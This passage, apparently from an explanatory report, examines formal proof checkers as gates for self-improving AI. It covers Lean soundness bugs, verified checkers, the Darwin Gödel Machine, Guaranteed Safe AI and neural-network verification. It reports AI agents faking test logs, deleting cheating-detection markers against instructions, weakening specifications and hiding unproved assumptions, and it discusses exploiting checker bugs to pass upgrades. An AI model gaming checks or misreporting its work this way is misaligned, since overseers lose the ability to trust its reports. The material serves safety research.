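2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
3. Does it prove that statement and not a similar one? Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's definition and found them identical.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's own proof checker and several others accepted it.

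In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT logged the run times for checking a 61.6-gigabyte proof file. The checker nanoda accepted the file in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64.

People soon had other ways to judge the proof besides the checkers. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues, again with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, as Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explained the main argument in 15 steps, and on 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page account. There are also two book-length versions in ordinary mathematical language, but AI wrote much of them and nobody has independently reviewed them in full. Critics have raised small technical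 points but no serious error. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1* (2026).

The shorter version is less than 0.5% as long as the original, so AI-written proofs may be far longer than necessary.

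### Why the checker is small

A proof assistant contains a lot of code that could be wrong, such as search procedures, shorthand notation and editing tools. Lean translates the output of this code into a minimal language, and only the proof checker, which reads that language, determines whether a proof is valid. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that this isolation is meant to make the system more trustworthy, because a finished proof can be exported and verified without trusting the rest of the system.

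The checker may still have a soundness bug, an error that lets it accept a proof of something false. With one such bug, a prover can prove anything. If the checker accepts 0 = 1, a prover can multiply both sides by any number n and conclude that n is 0. The number of forbidden actions in any plan is then also 0, so the checker would accept a proof that a planner avoids forbidden actions even if the planner takes them.

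Lean's developers therefore recommend running several checkers on the same exported proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in another written in a different programming language. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of Lean checkers, includes programs written in Rust, in Lean and in assembly language.

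### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is a famous unsolved problem. It states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Both Lean's checker and nanoda accepted the proof.

Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a soundness bug on 28 July, and Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, submitted a fix the same day. Lean's checker did not check one part of a complicated kind of definition. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, explains in its release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), that nanoda did not have this bug. But nanoda had an unrelated one, and Kumar built a single proof that exploited both.

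*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), a security advisory of 2 August, uses the Lean bug to prove 0 = 1 at the strictest setting without added axioms. A list of axioms like the one used to protect the xv6 proof would not have revealed the error. The advisory says that no stable release yet contained the fix, although Lean FRO dates its corrected release to 28 July.

The episode shows a limit to the argument for independent checkers. Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one faulty proof in a million, and their errors are unrelated. An accidental mistake then gets past both about once in a trillion. But a prover that has found one bug in each checker can combine them and get past both every time. Adding a third checker still helps, because the prover has to find a bug in that one too.

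That year, people using Claude Opus 4.6 also found seven soundness bugs in Rocq, the proof assistant in which agents first wrote the xv6 proof. Brossard quotes de Moura's reaction to the Collatz case: "This is going to keep happening." De Moura added that AIs are very good at exploiting such bugs. Lean FRO promised to invest in more testing and more independent checkers.

### Checkers that come with a proof

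In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, describes a more thorough remedy. He wrote con-leche after deciding that the real solution was a verified checker, one proved never to accept a false theorem. Such checkers already existed for other systems. Candle, for example, is a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light. Mario Carneiro had been working on one for Lean for years, but the underlying theory was unfinished in the summer of 2026.

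On 30 July Breitner asked Claude to help build a checker that would justify each step it took in a simpler logical system based on set theory, which was less ambitious than proving the whole checker correct in advance. For example, whenever the checker treated two expressions as equal, it would also have to prove that they stood for the same set. After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use. Breitner abandoned it and later built con-leche, whose correctness proof covers every run. Con-leche was ready in time for the Riemann proof, less than four months after he had started.

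According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, con-leche and a related checker called con-ron both have formal proofs of soundness "relative to set theory". These proofs also answer the worry that Lean's logic, rather than the code that implements it, might be flawed. Löb's theorem makes a qualification like "relative to set theory" unavoidable.

A verified checker can still fail to accept a valid proof. The versions of con-leche and con-ron supplied with Lean at the time did not accept the Riemann proof because it used a kind of definition they did not support, so Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche. This kind of failure lets no false theorem through, but checkers have to be extended as proofs become more varied, and each extension needs a new proof of soundness.

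### Faults outside the proof

Even a perfect checker establishes only what the theorem covers, and only if everything else in the trusted base works. Ten AI agents built and verified lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent searched lean-zip for bugs in April 2026. The experimenter had removed the theorems and documentation because the agent might have given up if it knew the code was verified. The agent ran the program on generated inputs more than 105 million times in about 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two faults elsewhere.

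The first error was in the part of the program that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file could list an enormous data size, and the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The other error was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n was the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes, and any data beyond that would overwrite other memory.

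The second fault matters more for self-verification because other programs also depend on the runtime. con-leche is written in Lean, so it needs Lean's compiler and runtime to work as its proof assumes. There is no evidence that this fault affected the Riemann proof. con-ron is written in Rust and does not depend on Lean's runtime.

Axioms are also part of the trusted base. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the Riemann result to a wider family of functions. Its proof takes three theorems from the literature as axioms. Root.cz reports that the proof passed an independent check, but that someone still has to confirm that the axioms match the published theorems exactly.

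### Building checkers with agents nobody trusts

In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), Tobias Philipp of the German security company secunet tried to reduce what people have to trust when AI agents write everything, including the checkers. Many automatic verifiers rely on large solvers. When a solver reports that "no attack exists", the user has nothing to inspect, as with a claim that a program has no bug. Such reports are sometimes wrong, and Philipp cites dozens of known soundness bugs in z3, one of the most widely used solvers.

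He therefore accepts such an answer only with a certificate. Suppose a solver claims that no values of x and y satisfy four conditions: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". If x is false, the first condition requires y to be true and the second then fails, so x must be true. Then the third condition requires y to be true and the fourth fails. The certificate lists which conditions to use at each step, so the checker never has to search and is simple enough to verify. A verified checker can also be fast. Philipp's verified checker for these certificates was as fast as the best unverified one on a single thread and faster on eight.

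For most kinds of certificate, separate agents wrote two checkers, one proved correct in Isabelle and the other in a verifier for Rust programs. Verifying 20 software packages, including the checkers themselves, produced 3,726 solver queries, and the checkers certified all of them. The project also found soundness bugs in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, including z3.

In Philipp's system, a different agent rebuilds everything from a clean copy and repeats the tests, because an agent's evidence about its own work does not count. A passed proof is not enough, as one test shows. The system made deliberate changes to a checker to see whether verification would detect them. One altered version swapped the commands that report success and failure, so the program printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate. This version still passed verification because the proof covered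 the checker's decision but not the step that reported it. The project then extended the proof to cover that step.

When the project attacked its own safeguards, the verified checkers stopped every attempt. The ordinary software around them, which is meant to stop agents from editing specifications or hiding unproved assumptions, failed in six places before it was repaired. That software still runs under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable it might succeed.

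### A stronger prover against a fixed checker

A better prover is also better at finding soundness bugs. *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug a wager*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that rewarding models for getting past formal tools that are not robust will teach them to exploit those tools. It adds that a model trained to defeat both Lean's checker and its own monitors could probably fool many people too.

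So far there is only indirect evidence that AI agents will exploit bugs in a proof checker. Breitner writes that he has not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody explicitly asked it to. But agents do take easier shortcuts. Philipp cites a coding agent that silenced failing proof steps by adding an assumption and still reported success, and a model that learned to assume a contradiction, from which everything follows. Adding an assumption is much easier than finding a soundness bug, and most gates now check for it. As developers block the easier shortcuts, exploiting soundness bugs becomes relatively more attractive, so Breitner's observation is weak evidence about future systems.

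However, the same small checker can serve a system as it grows, and fixing a bug in it protects every later upgrade. Defenders can use the same models to look for bugs first, as people did with Rocq. A verified checker then rules out whole classes of error, no matter who is looking for them. By the yardstick, establishing the checker's soundness takes the least effort of any part of self-verification, because it has to be repeated only when the checker changes.

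Part of the remaining problem is timing. The Collatz bug was public for three days before de Moura submitted a fix, and a system that upgraded itself every day could have installed three versions in that time. Brossard recommends rechecking old proofs with the corrected checker, which is possible if someone has kept them. That would expose a bad upgrade, but by then the upgraded system would have been running for days, possibly with access to its own gate. The corrected checker and the stored proofs therefore have to be somewhere the system cannot change them.

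## Why "reasons better" has no formal specification

A proof checker can confirm only the statement it is given. For some upgrades that statement is easy to write, because the new version should do exactly what the old one did. Examples are a faster routine for multiplying matrices and a new inference engine, the software that runs a trained neural network. Other upgrades are meant to change what the system does, such as a new planner that makes better plans. The old planner can't serve as the specification for the new one, because a new planner that always matched it would be no better.

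### When the old version is the specification

Suppose a system replaces the schoolbook method for multiplying matrices with Strassen's faster one. The specification fits on one line: for all matrices A and B, the new routine returns the same product as the old one. Let A have the rows (a, b) and (c, d), and let B have the rows (e, f) and (g, h). The schoolbook method computes the top-left entry of the product as ae + bg. Strassen's method computes it as

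(a + d)(e + h) + d(g − e) − (a + b)h + (b − d)(g + h).

Multiplying out the brackets gives twelve terms. Ten of them cancel, which leaves ae + bg. Similar algebra verifies the other three entries, and the proof extends to larger matrices by treating blocks of numbers as single entries. It holds for every pair of matrices, whatever the system uses them for.

Computer rounding complicates this slightly. In the usual 64-bit format, 10<sup>20</sup> + 1 rounds to 10<sup>20</sup>, so (10<sup>20</sup> + 1) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, while (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) + 1 gives 1. Strassen's method adds in a different order, so the specification has to allow small differences, and somebody has to decide how small. If the matrices belong to a neural network, a tiny difference can occasionally change which word the network outputs. The new routine also inherits any mistake in the old one.

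These are manageable problems, and a system could gain a lot from such upgrades. A faster planner gets more done before a deadline. But if the upgrade changes only its speed, the old planner would eventually have found every plan the new one produces.

### Trying to specify a better planner

The old and new planners may both meet the planner's original specification, so it doesn't establish which one is better.

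A stricter specification might require the new planner to do at least as well as the old one on every problem and better on at least one. Hardly any real improvement would pass, because upgrading a general system usually makes it worse at something, as Yampolskiy pointed out.

Comparing averages avoids this, but the result then depends on which tasks the average covers. Suppose the two planners succeed at these rates:

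| Task | Old planner | New planner |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 80% | 90% |
| Repairs | 60% | 50% |

If 70 per cent of the tasks are deliveries, the new planner is better, averaging 78 per cent against the old one's 74. If only 30 per cent are deliveries, the old planner is better, averaging 66 per cent against 62. The specification therefore has to state how common each kind of task is. People also tend to give a more capable system new kinds of work, so the mix of tasks used to judge one upgrade may be wrong for the next.

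Using a success rate also requires a way to tell whether a plan would succeed. Whether a parcel arrives depends on traffic, weather and locked doors, so a proof about deliveries needs a mathematical model of all these. And somebody has to decide what counts as a good outcome, for example whether a faster delivery is worth waking the neighbours.

Written out, the score of a planner P is

J(P) = Σ<sub>t</sub> D(t) Σ<sub>w</sub> M(w | t, P(t)) V(t, w).

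D(t) is the share of tasks that are of type t. M is the model of the world, which gives the probability that the plan P(t) leads to the outcome w. V(t, w) is the value of that outcome. A gate could require a proof that J is higher for the new planner than for the old one. That claim is precise and may well be provable, but the proof would hold only for D, M and V as written. If M leaves out a closed bridge, the gate can accept a valid proof and install a worse planner.

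Some kinds of reasoning avoid most of this difficulty. The rules of chess cover everything that can happen in a game, and a theorem prover is better in a clear sense if it proves more theorems from a fixed list within an hour. General reasoning has no comparable set of rules. D would have to cover every question the system might face, and V would have to rank careful judgements that people disagree about.

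### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a self-improving system that demands a proof of this kind before every change. The machine starts with one program that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. Its utility is the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life. It works as follows:

1. The designers give the machine axioms about itself, its surroundings and its goal.
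2. The searcher runs many short programs, which write candidate replacements for the machine's code and derive theorems from the axioms.
3. It looks for a theorem that switching to a particular replacement at a stated time gives higher utility than keeping the present code and continuing to search.
4. If it finds one before that time, it makes the switch. The replacement may rewrite anything in the software, including the searcher.

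The theorem accounts for the possibility that further searching might find a better replacement, so Schmidhuber calls each switch globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent.

The six groups of axioms describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, the environment, the rules of arithmetic and probability, the machine's initial state, and the utility function. The environment axioms serve the same purpose as M in the planner's score, because they restrict how the world can respond to the machine's actions. They can be very weak, for example requiring only that the world follow some unknown probability distribution that a computer could calculate, or strong enough to make the world completely predictable. Stronger axioms make it easier for the searcher to prove a benefit, but they are more likely to be false.

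Schmidhuber's examples of easy proofs avoid this trade-off. In one, the environment is so simple that the machine earns the most reward by repeatedly pressing a lever. In another, the machine doubles the speed of part of its proof searcher, which is worthwhile whatever the exact utility, as long as the change takes little time. That upgrade preserves behaviour, so proving it worthwhile requires almost no knowledge of the world.

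The search is also impractical. The initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If the program it needs has 20 instructions, each chosen from 20 possibilities, the search could take about 20<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>26</sup>, times as long as running that program alone. The machine may replace its searcher with a faster one, but it must first use the slow one to find the proof for that replacement.

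The machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, as must any gate that requires proofs. Schmidhuber accepts this because he thinks humans cannot do much in such cases either. But people often adopt unproved improvements when the evidence for them is good.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proofs with scores on programming tasks. They considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. For example, a tool for running tests might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on the underlying model's training.

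Their first agent combined a fixed language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent studies the records of its own test runs, proposes a change and edits its own code, but not the model's weights.

The new version then attempts 10 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising versions attempt 200 in total. The archive keeps every working version, including those that score lower than their parents. Two of the best agent's ancestors did, so a gate that accepted only immediate improvements would have missed that agent.

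Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real bugs in Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages.

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, after evolving on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used during the run | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
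| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen, so they weren't specific to one test. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also improved with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its score rose from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent. But the size of the gain depended on the tasks an agent had evolved on. On SWE-bench, the agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points, while the one evolved on SWE-bench gained 30.

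The method assumes that an agent with a higher score is also better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a programming task. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence for this, since progress soon slowed when the first agent did all the rewriting. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on clades (an ancestor and all its descendants). That measure is closer to the ability that matters for self-improvement, but it still needs a benchmark to score the descendants.

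The agents sometimes cheated on the checks. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped build the system, describes an agent that faked a record of passing tests it had never run. The agent later read this record and treated its code as tested.

The researchers then asked the system to fix this habit. Their program inserted markers whenever an agent really used a tool, so a marker in the model's ordinary text revealed a fake. One version improved the detection of fakes and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored 2 after only two changes but still faked its use of tools. It got that score because it had removed the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents because this kind of cheating was more common when agents could read it.

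A gate that relied on the score would have chosen the agent that cheated over the better one. The researchers caught the cheating by reading the changes, which was feasible because the edits were short and the archive recorded all of them. They had also kept the archive and the selection procedure outside the agents' control. Later systems, including Hyperagents, can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves (*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, 2026), which gives a reviewer more to check.

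### Wrong specifications in ordinary software

Specifications can fail even when everyone agrees what a program should do. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes about 78,000 lines of security software, nearly all of it written by AI agents in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada that comes with an automatic verifier. The verifier proved all 49,280 claims it checked, but for most parts of the software, those claims ruled out only errors such as overflows and reads outside permitted memory.

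One part implemented SSH, a standard for secure connections between computers. An agent had swapped two of the values from which both sides calculate their encryption keys. The opening exchange worked because it didn't use those keys, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp's program tried to communicate with OpenSSH, an established implementation. Another program packed two bits into each number, which was right only for the smallest version of an encryption scheme. It passed the published tests for that version, and only the tests for larger versions exposed the mistake. The formal specifications omitted both points, although the standards covered them.

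In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found similar gaps in three verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together. None of the 16 bugs they found were in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were in the unverified code around those protocols, but some were in the specifications.

A specification can also assume away the problem it is supposed to address. In the xv6 project, an agent proved a theorem that the file system survives a power failure. The theorem was vacuous because it assumed that the computer restarted each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, so a crash could not have damaged anything. The agent had recorded this in a long design document, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich had not read it in full and found out only when they asked whether all the remaining work was done.

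In the SSH case, a written standard and an independent program were available to expose the mistake. A planner meant to surpass every existing planner has neither. The main evidence that its specification is wrong would be how its plans turn out, and by then the system would already have installed the planner.

### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes specifications for an AI's effects on the world. Omohundro, who made the optimistic case in 2007, co-wrote the paper. Its approach combines a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model or bounds the probability that it fails.

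"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 1, human judges rely on their intuitions. Level 3 covers hand-written rules for limited properties, such as keeping a robot from hitting anything. Level 7 would encode everything people might want in every situation.

Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep pushing for a higher score. A guarantee based on such a specification could therefore show that a new planner stays within acceptable limits, but not that it reasons better than the old one.

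Andrew Dickson disputes even this narrower aim. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed against programming errors, but it didn't guarantee that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

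He expects the models to be far out of reach for the threats that matter most. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect people, a model would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need data about the body's starting state. Google researchers produced 1.4 petabytes of data by mapping a millionth of a human brain, so mapping a whole brain in the same detail would produce about a million times as much.

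Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. Over 1,000 steps, that guarantee is 99.9 per cent if the chance of error per step is one in a million, but only 37 per cent if it is one in a thousand. Long plans therefore need extremely accurate models, and somebody has to justify the value of ε.

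They add that an AI that can reliably carry out dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. But the AI might make those predictions with a neural network that nobody can inspect. A guarantee also has to cover every plan the AI might choose, while an attacker needs to find only one that works. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to build such models, but it doesn't make them accurate.

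A reply posted under Dickson's essay objects that he attacks a much broader proposal than advocates had made. They had suggested, for example, DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine that refuses every sequence on a list needs no model of the human body, because its specification covers only sequences. But the list doesn't include a harmful virus that nobody has seen before. A guarantee limited to listed sequences looks achievable, but Dickson's objections apply to the broader proposal.

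Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar distinction in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says the broad proposals require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

AI agents have made proofs much easier to produce since Dalrymple and colleagues wrote, but that doesn't supply the missing biology. Even a formal model of a computer needs evidence from outside mathematics. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran short programs on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip, then proved that their model allowed each result they had observed. These tests could miss a case where the model was wrong. Cities and people would be harder to model, because they aren't built to follow a written standard as processors are.

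### Partial specifications and specifications written by AI

A gate can still use proofs for the parts of an upgrade that people know how to specify. It might require a proof that the new planner never uses a forbidden action and always answers within a minute, then use a benchmark to measure the quality of its plans. This would rule out some disasters in advance, but the gate could still approve a planner that scored well on the benchmark while its judgement got worse on other tasks.

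Somebody has to write even these partial specifications, as Cade Metz notes in a *New York Times* report on start-ups building AI systems to verify software.

AI can write specifications too, but an agent that has to supply both the specification and the proof can make its work easier by weakening the specification. Early in the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich kept specifications and proofs in the same files. Agents would change a function's specification to make the proof easier, sometimes until the specification required nothing. The researchers then put specifications in separate files, which made it clearer to the agents what they should leave alone. In Philipp's project, after he forbade agents to add assumptions to get past failed proofs, an agent began to exclude whole sections of code from verification. He couldn't ban this completely, because some code, such as the part that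 handles network connections, has to be excluded.

People don't have to check every specification, though. Most of those in the xv6 project describe single functions and are only steps towards the main theorem. If an agent makes one too weak, the proofs that rely on it fail, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich could concentrate on checking that the main theorem and the model of the computer were right. This helps a checker keep pace, because a system can gain thousands of functions without its main theorem getting longer.

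For a behaviour-preserving upgrade, the main theorem can be as short as the statement that the new version does what the old one did. For a better planner, the main theorem is the claim about J, and an error in D, M or V won't make any other proof fail. Dalrymple and colleagues put AI-written specifications at level 5 of their scale, provided that people audit every part. An auditor can test a specification by searching for plans it permits, such as one that takes a thousand years. AI can help with the search, but a person has to recognise that a permitted plan is unacceptable. If the system both writes and approves the specification, any mistake it makes about what counts as better becomes part of the standard for its successors, and the proof checker will accept upgrades that meet that standard.

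## What can be proved about a neural network

If the new planner is a neural network, even a partial specification is hard to prove. The program that runs a network is short. For each layer, it multiplies the previous layer's numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function. The usual choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write a whole layer as one formula:

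V<sub>i</sub> = ReLU(W<sub>i</sub>V<sub>i−1</sub> + B<sub>i</sub>)

V<sub>i</sub> is the list of numbers that layer i produces, W<sub>i</sub> contains the layer's weights and B<sub>i</sub> is a list of constants, also learned.

Engineers could prove that a program computes this formula correctly for any weights. Because the same proof would cover both a sensible planner and a dangerous one, it would establish almost nothing about how a particular network behaves.

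Engineers also can't prove a trained network correct one function at a time, as they do with ordinary software, because nobody specified what any part of it should do. A verifier has to work with the network's weights.

### Robustness

Nobody has a formal specification of "this picture shows a stop sign", so researchers usually try to prove robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. A network is robust at a picture x, up to a limit ε, if it gives the same answer for every picture in which each pixel value differs from its value in x by at most ε.

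Testing cannot establish this because there are too many pictures to try. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value could only go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there would already be about 10<sup>1465</sup> pictures.

Robustness does not require a model of the world, but it is a weak property. It covers only inputs close to one given input, and the network's answer for them may be wrong, as with a planner that is perfectly robust because it always reports that no plan exists.

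### Bound propagation by hand

Suppose a network reads two measurements, u = 3 and v = 1, each of which may be off by up to 0.1. Two neurons compute p = ReLU(u + v) and q = ReLU(u − v), and a third computes y = ReLU(p + q). The network answers "go" if y is above 5.7. We want to prove that it answers "go" for all measurements within this error range.

Bound propagation sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers:

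1. The input u lies between 2.9 and 3.1, and v lies between 0.9 and 1.1.
2. So p lies between 3.8 and 4.2, and q lies between 2.9 − 1.1 = 1.8 and 3.1 − 0.9 = 2.2.
3. Adding these ranges puts y between 5.6 and 6.4.

The calculated range for y extends below 5.7, so the proof fails even though the property is true. Both u + v and u − v are always positive here, so the ReLUs change nothing and y = (u + v) + (u − v) = 2u, which lies between 5.8 and 6.2. For y to reach 5.6, v would have to be 0.9 in the first neuron and 1.1 in the second. The calculation includes this impossible case because it treats p and q as unrelated.

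The computed range always contains the true one, so a successful proof is valid, but a failed one leaves the question open. The gap tends to widen with depth. Suppose each further layer again has two neurons, one that adds the previous layer's two values and one that subtracts them. For the adding neuron, the ranges are:

| Layer | Computed range | True range | Computed width ÷ true width |
|---|---|---|---|
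| 1 | 3.8 to 4.2 | 3.8 to 4.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.6 to 6.4 | 5.8 to 6.2 | 2 |
| 4 | 10.4 to 13.6 | 11.6 to 12.4 | 4 |
| 6 | 17.6 to 30.4 | 23.2 to 24.8 | 8 |

Better verifiers pass formulas from layer to layer. They would record that p = u + v and q = u − v, so v cancels. But the formulas stop being exact when a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative. If v could be as large as 4, q would equal u − v for some inputs and 0 for others. The verifier must then either use looser bounds or check the two cases separately. With n such ReLUs there can be 2<sup>n</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>90</sup> for 300 ReLUs.

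### Why exact answers are hard

No verifier is likely to avoid this explosion for every network. Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate even a simple property is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem in NP.

This is because ReLUs can compute logical operations. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" is ReLU(x + y − 1), "not x" is 1 − x, and "x or y" is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). A network can therefore evaluate any 3-SAT formula, and some extra ReLUs can reject inputs other than 0 and 1. Deciding whether the network can ever output "true" is then the same as deciding whether the formula has a solution.

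Trained networks may be much easier to verify than this worst case. Katz and colleagues wrote a program, Reluplex, that postpones splitting into cases for as long as possible, and in their experiments it could ignore many of the ReLUs. They used it on 45 prototype networks, each with 300 ReLUs, for avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that a network never classifies the path as clear when another aircraft is close and on a collision course.

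A system always has enough computing power to find loose bounds, because computing simple ranges takes only a few times as much work as running the network. Finding exact answers can, in the worst case, take more work than any fixed exponent k allows.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Four of the test sets show the range:

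| Network | Weights | Property | Time limit per question | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Correct advice across ranges of flight situations | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same answer after small pixel changes | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Same answer after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
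| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same answer after pixel changes of up to 1/255 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

The aircraft networks are the ones from 2017. Some of the original checks took days and others never finished, but in 2026 three tools settled all 186 checks within about two minutes each.

The table also shows that the number of weights predicts difficulty poorly. The winner settled every question about VGG-16 but failed on more than a third of those about vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, use more complicated operations than ReLUs. The winner's developers had proposed the transformer test set and left out the questions that a simple method could prove, so the winner would have done better on randomly chosen pictures.

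In one of the report's experiments, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make them provably robust. The verifier α,β-CROWN still ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. In one comparison, widening the network raised its accuracy from 83.5 to 85.4 per cent. But the share of images for which the verifier could prove both a correct answer and robustness fell from 66.0 to 60.3 per cent, and the number of timeouts more than doubled. In the other two comparisons the provable share barely changed, so more capable networks are not always harder to verify.

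AI has begun to improve the verifiers too. Developers used Claude Code to build the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months, and it settled 3,108 questions without a wrong answer. AI coding tools make new verifiers easier to build, but they don't make verification any easier in the worst case.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers. These results may be correct, but the developers of α,β-CROWN had left most pictures with counterexamples out of this test set, so there were few cases that could show a reported proof to be false. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other test sets. The organisers want every tool to eventually supply a proof when it reports that no counterexample exists.

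### The distance to language models

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, about 1,300 times as many as VGG-16 and more than two million times as many as the vision transformers in the competition.

Robustness is also harder to define for text, because adding "not" changes only one word but reverses a sentence's meaning. To get around this, safeNLP, one of the competition's test sets, uses sentences reworded by a language model. Each version is turned into a list of 30 numbers, and a box is drawn around the results. The verifier then checks whether a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The winner settled all 1,080 questions, and in 662 of them it found a point that the classifier gets wrong. Some of those points may not match any real sentence. The proofs cover the classifier, which has about 4,000 weights, but not the much larger model that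 turned the sentences into numbers.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. Attention heads determine how much a transformer draws on each word when it processes another. Earlier researchers had classified two heads in the first layer as detectors of repeated words. For one head, Zhang and colleagues proved for all 60 test sentences that a tiny change to the numbers representing the words would not change which word received the most attention. For the other head, they could prove this for only one sentence.

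The changes were extremely small. Even the larger ones reached only 3 to 7 per cent of the way to the nearest different word, so the proofs don't cover any actual rewording. Results for later layers also rely on an error term that the researchers estimated by sampling, adding a safety margin. One sample took about 45 minutes on a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights.

### Proofs that use an explanation

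A verifier that treats every weight alike does not use knowledge of how a network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested whether such knowledge can shorten proofs about tiny single-layer transformers trained to find the largest number in a list.

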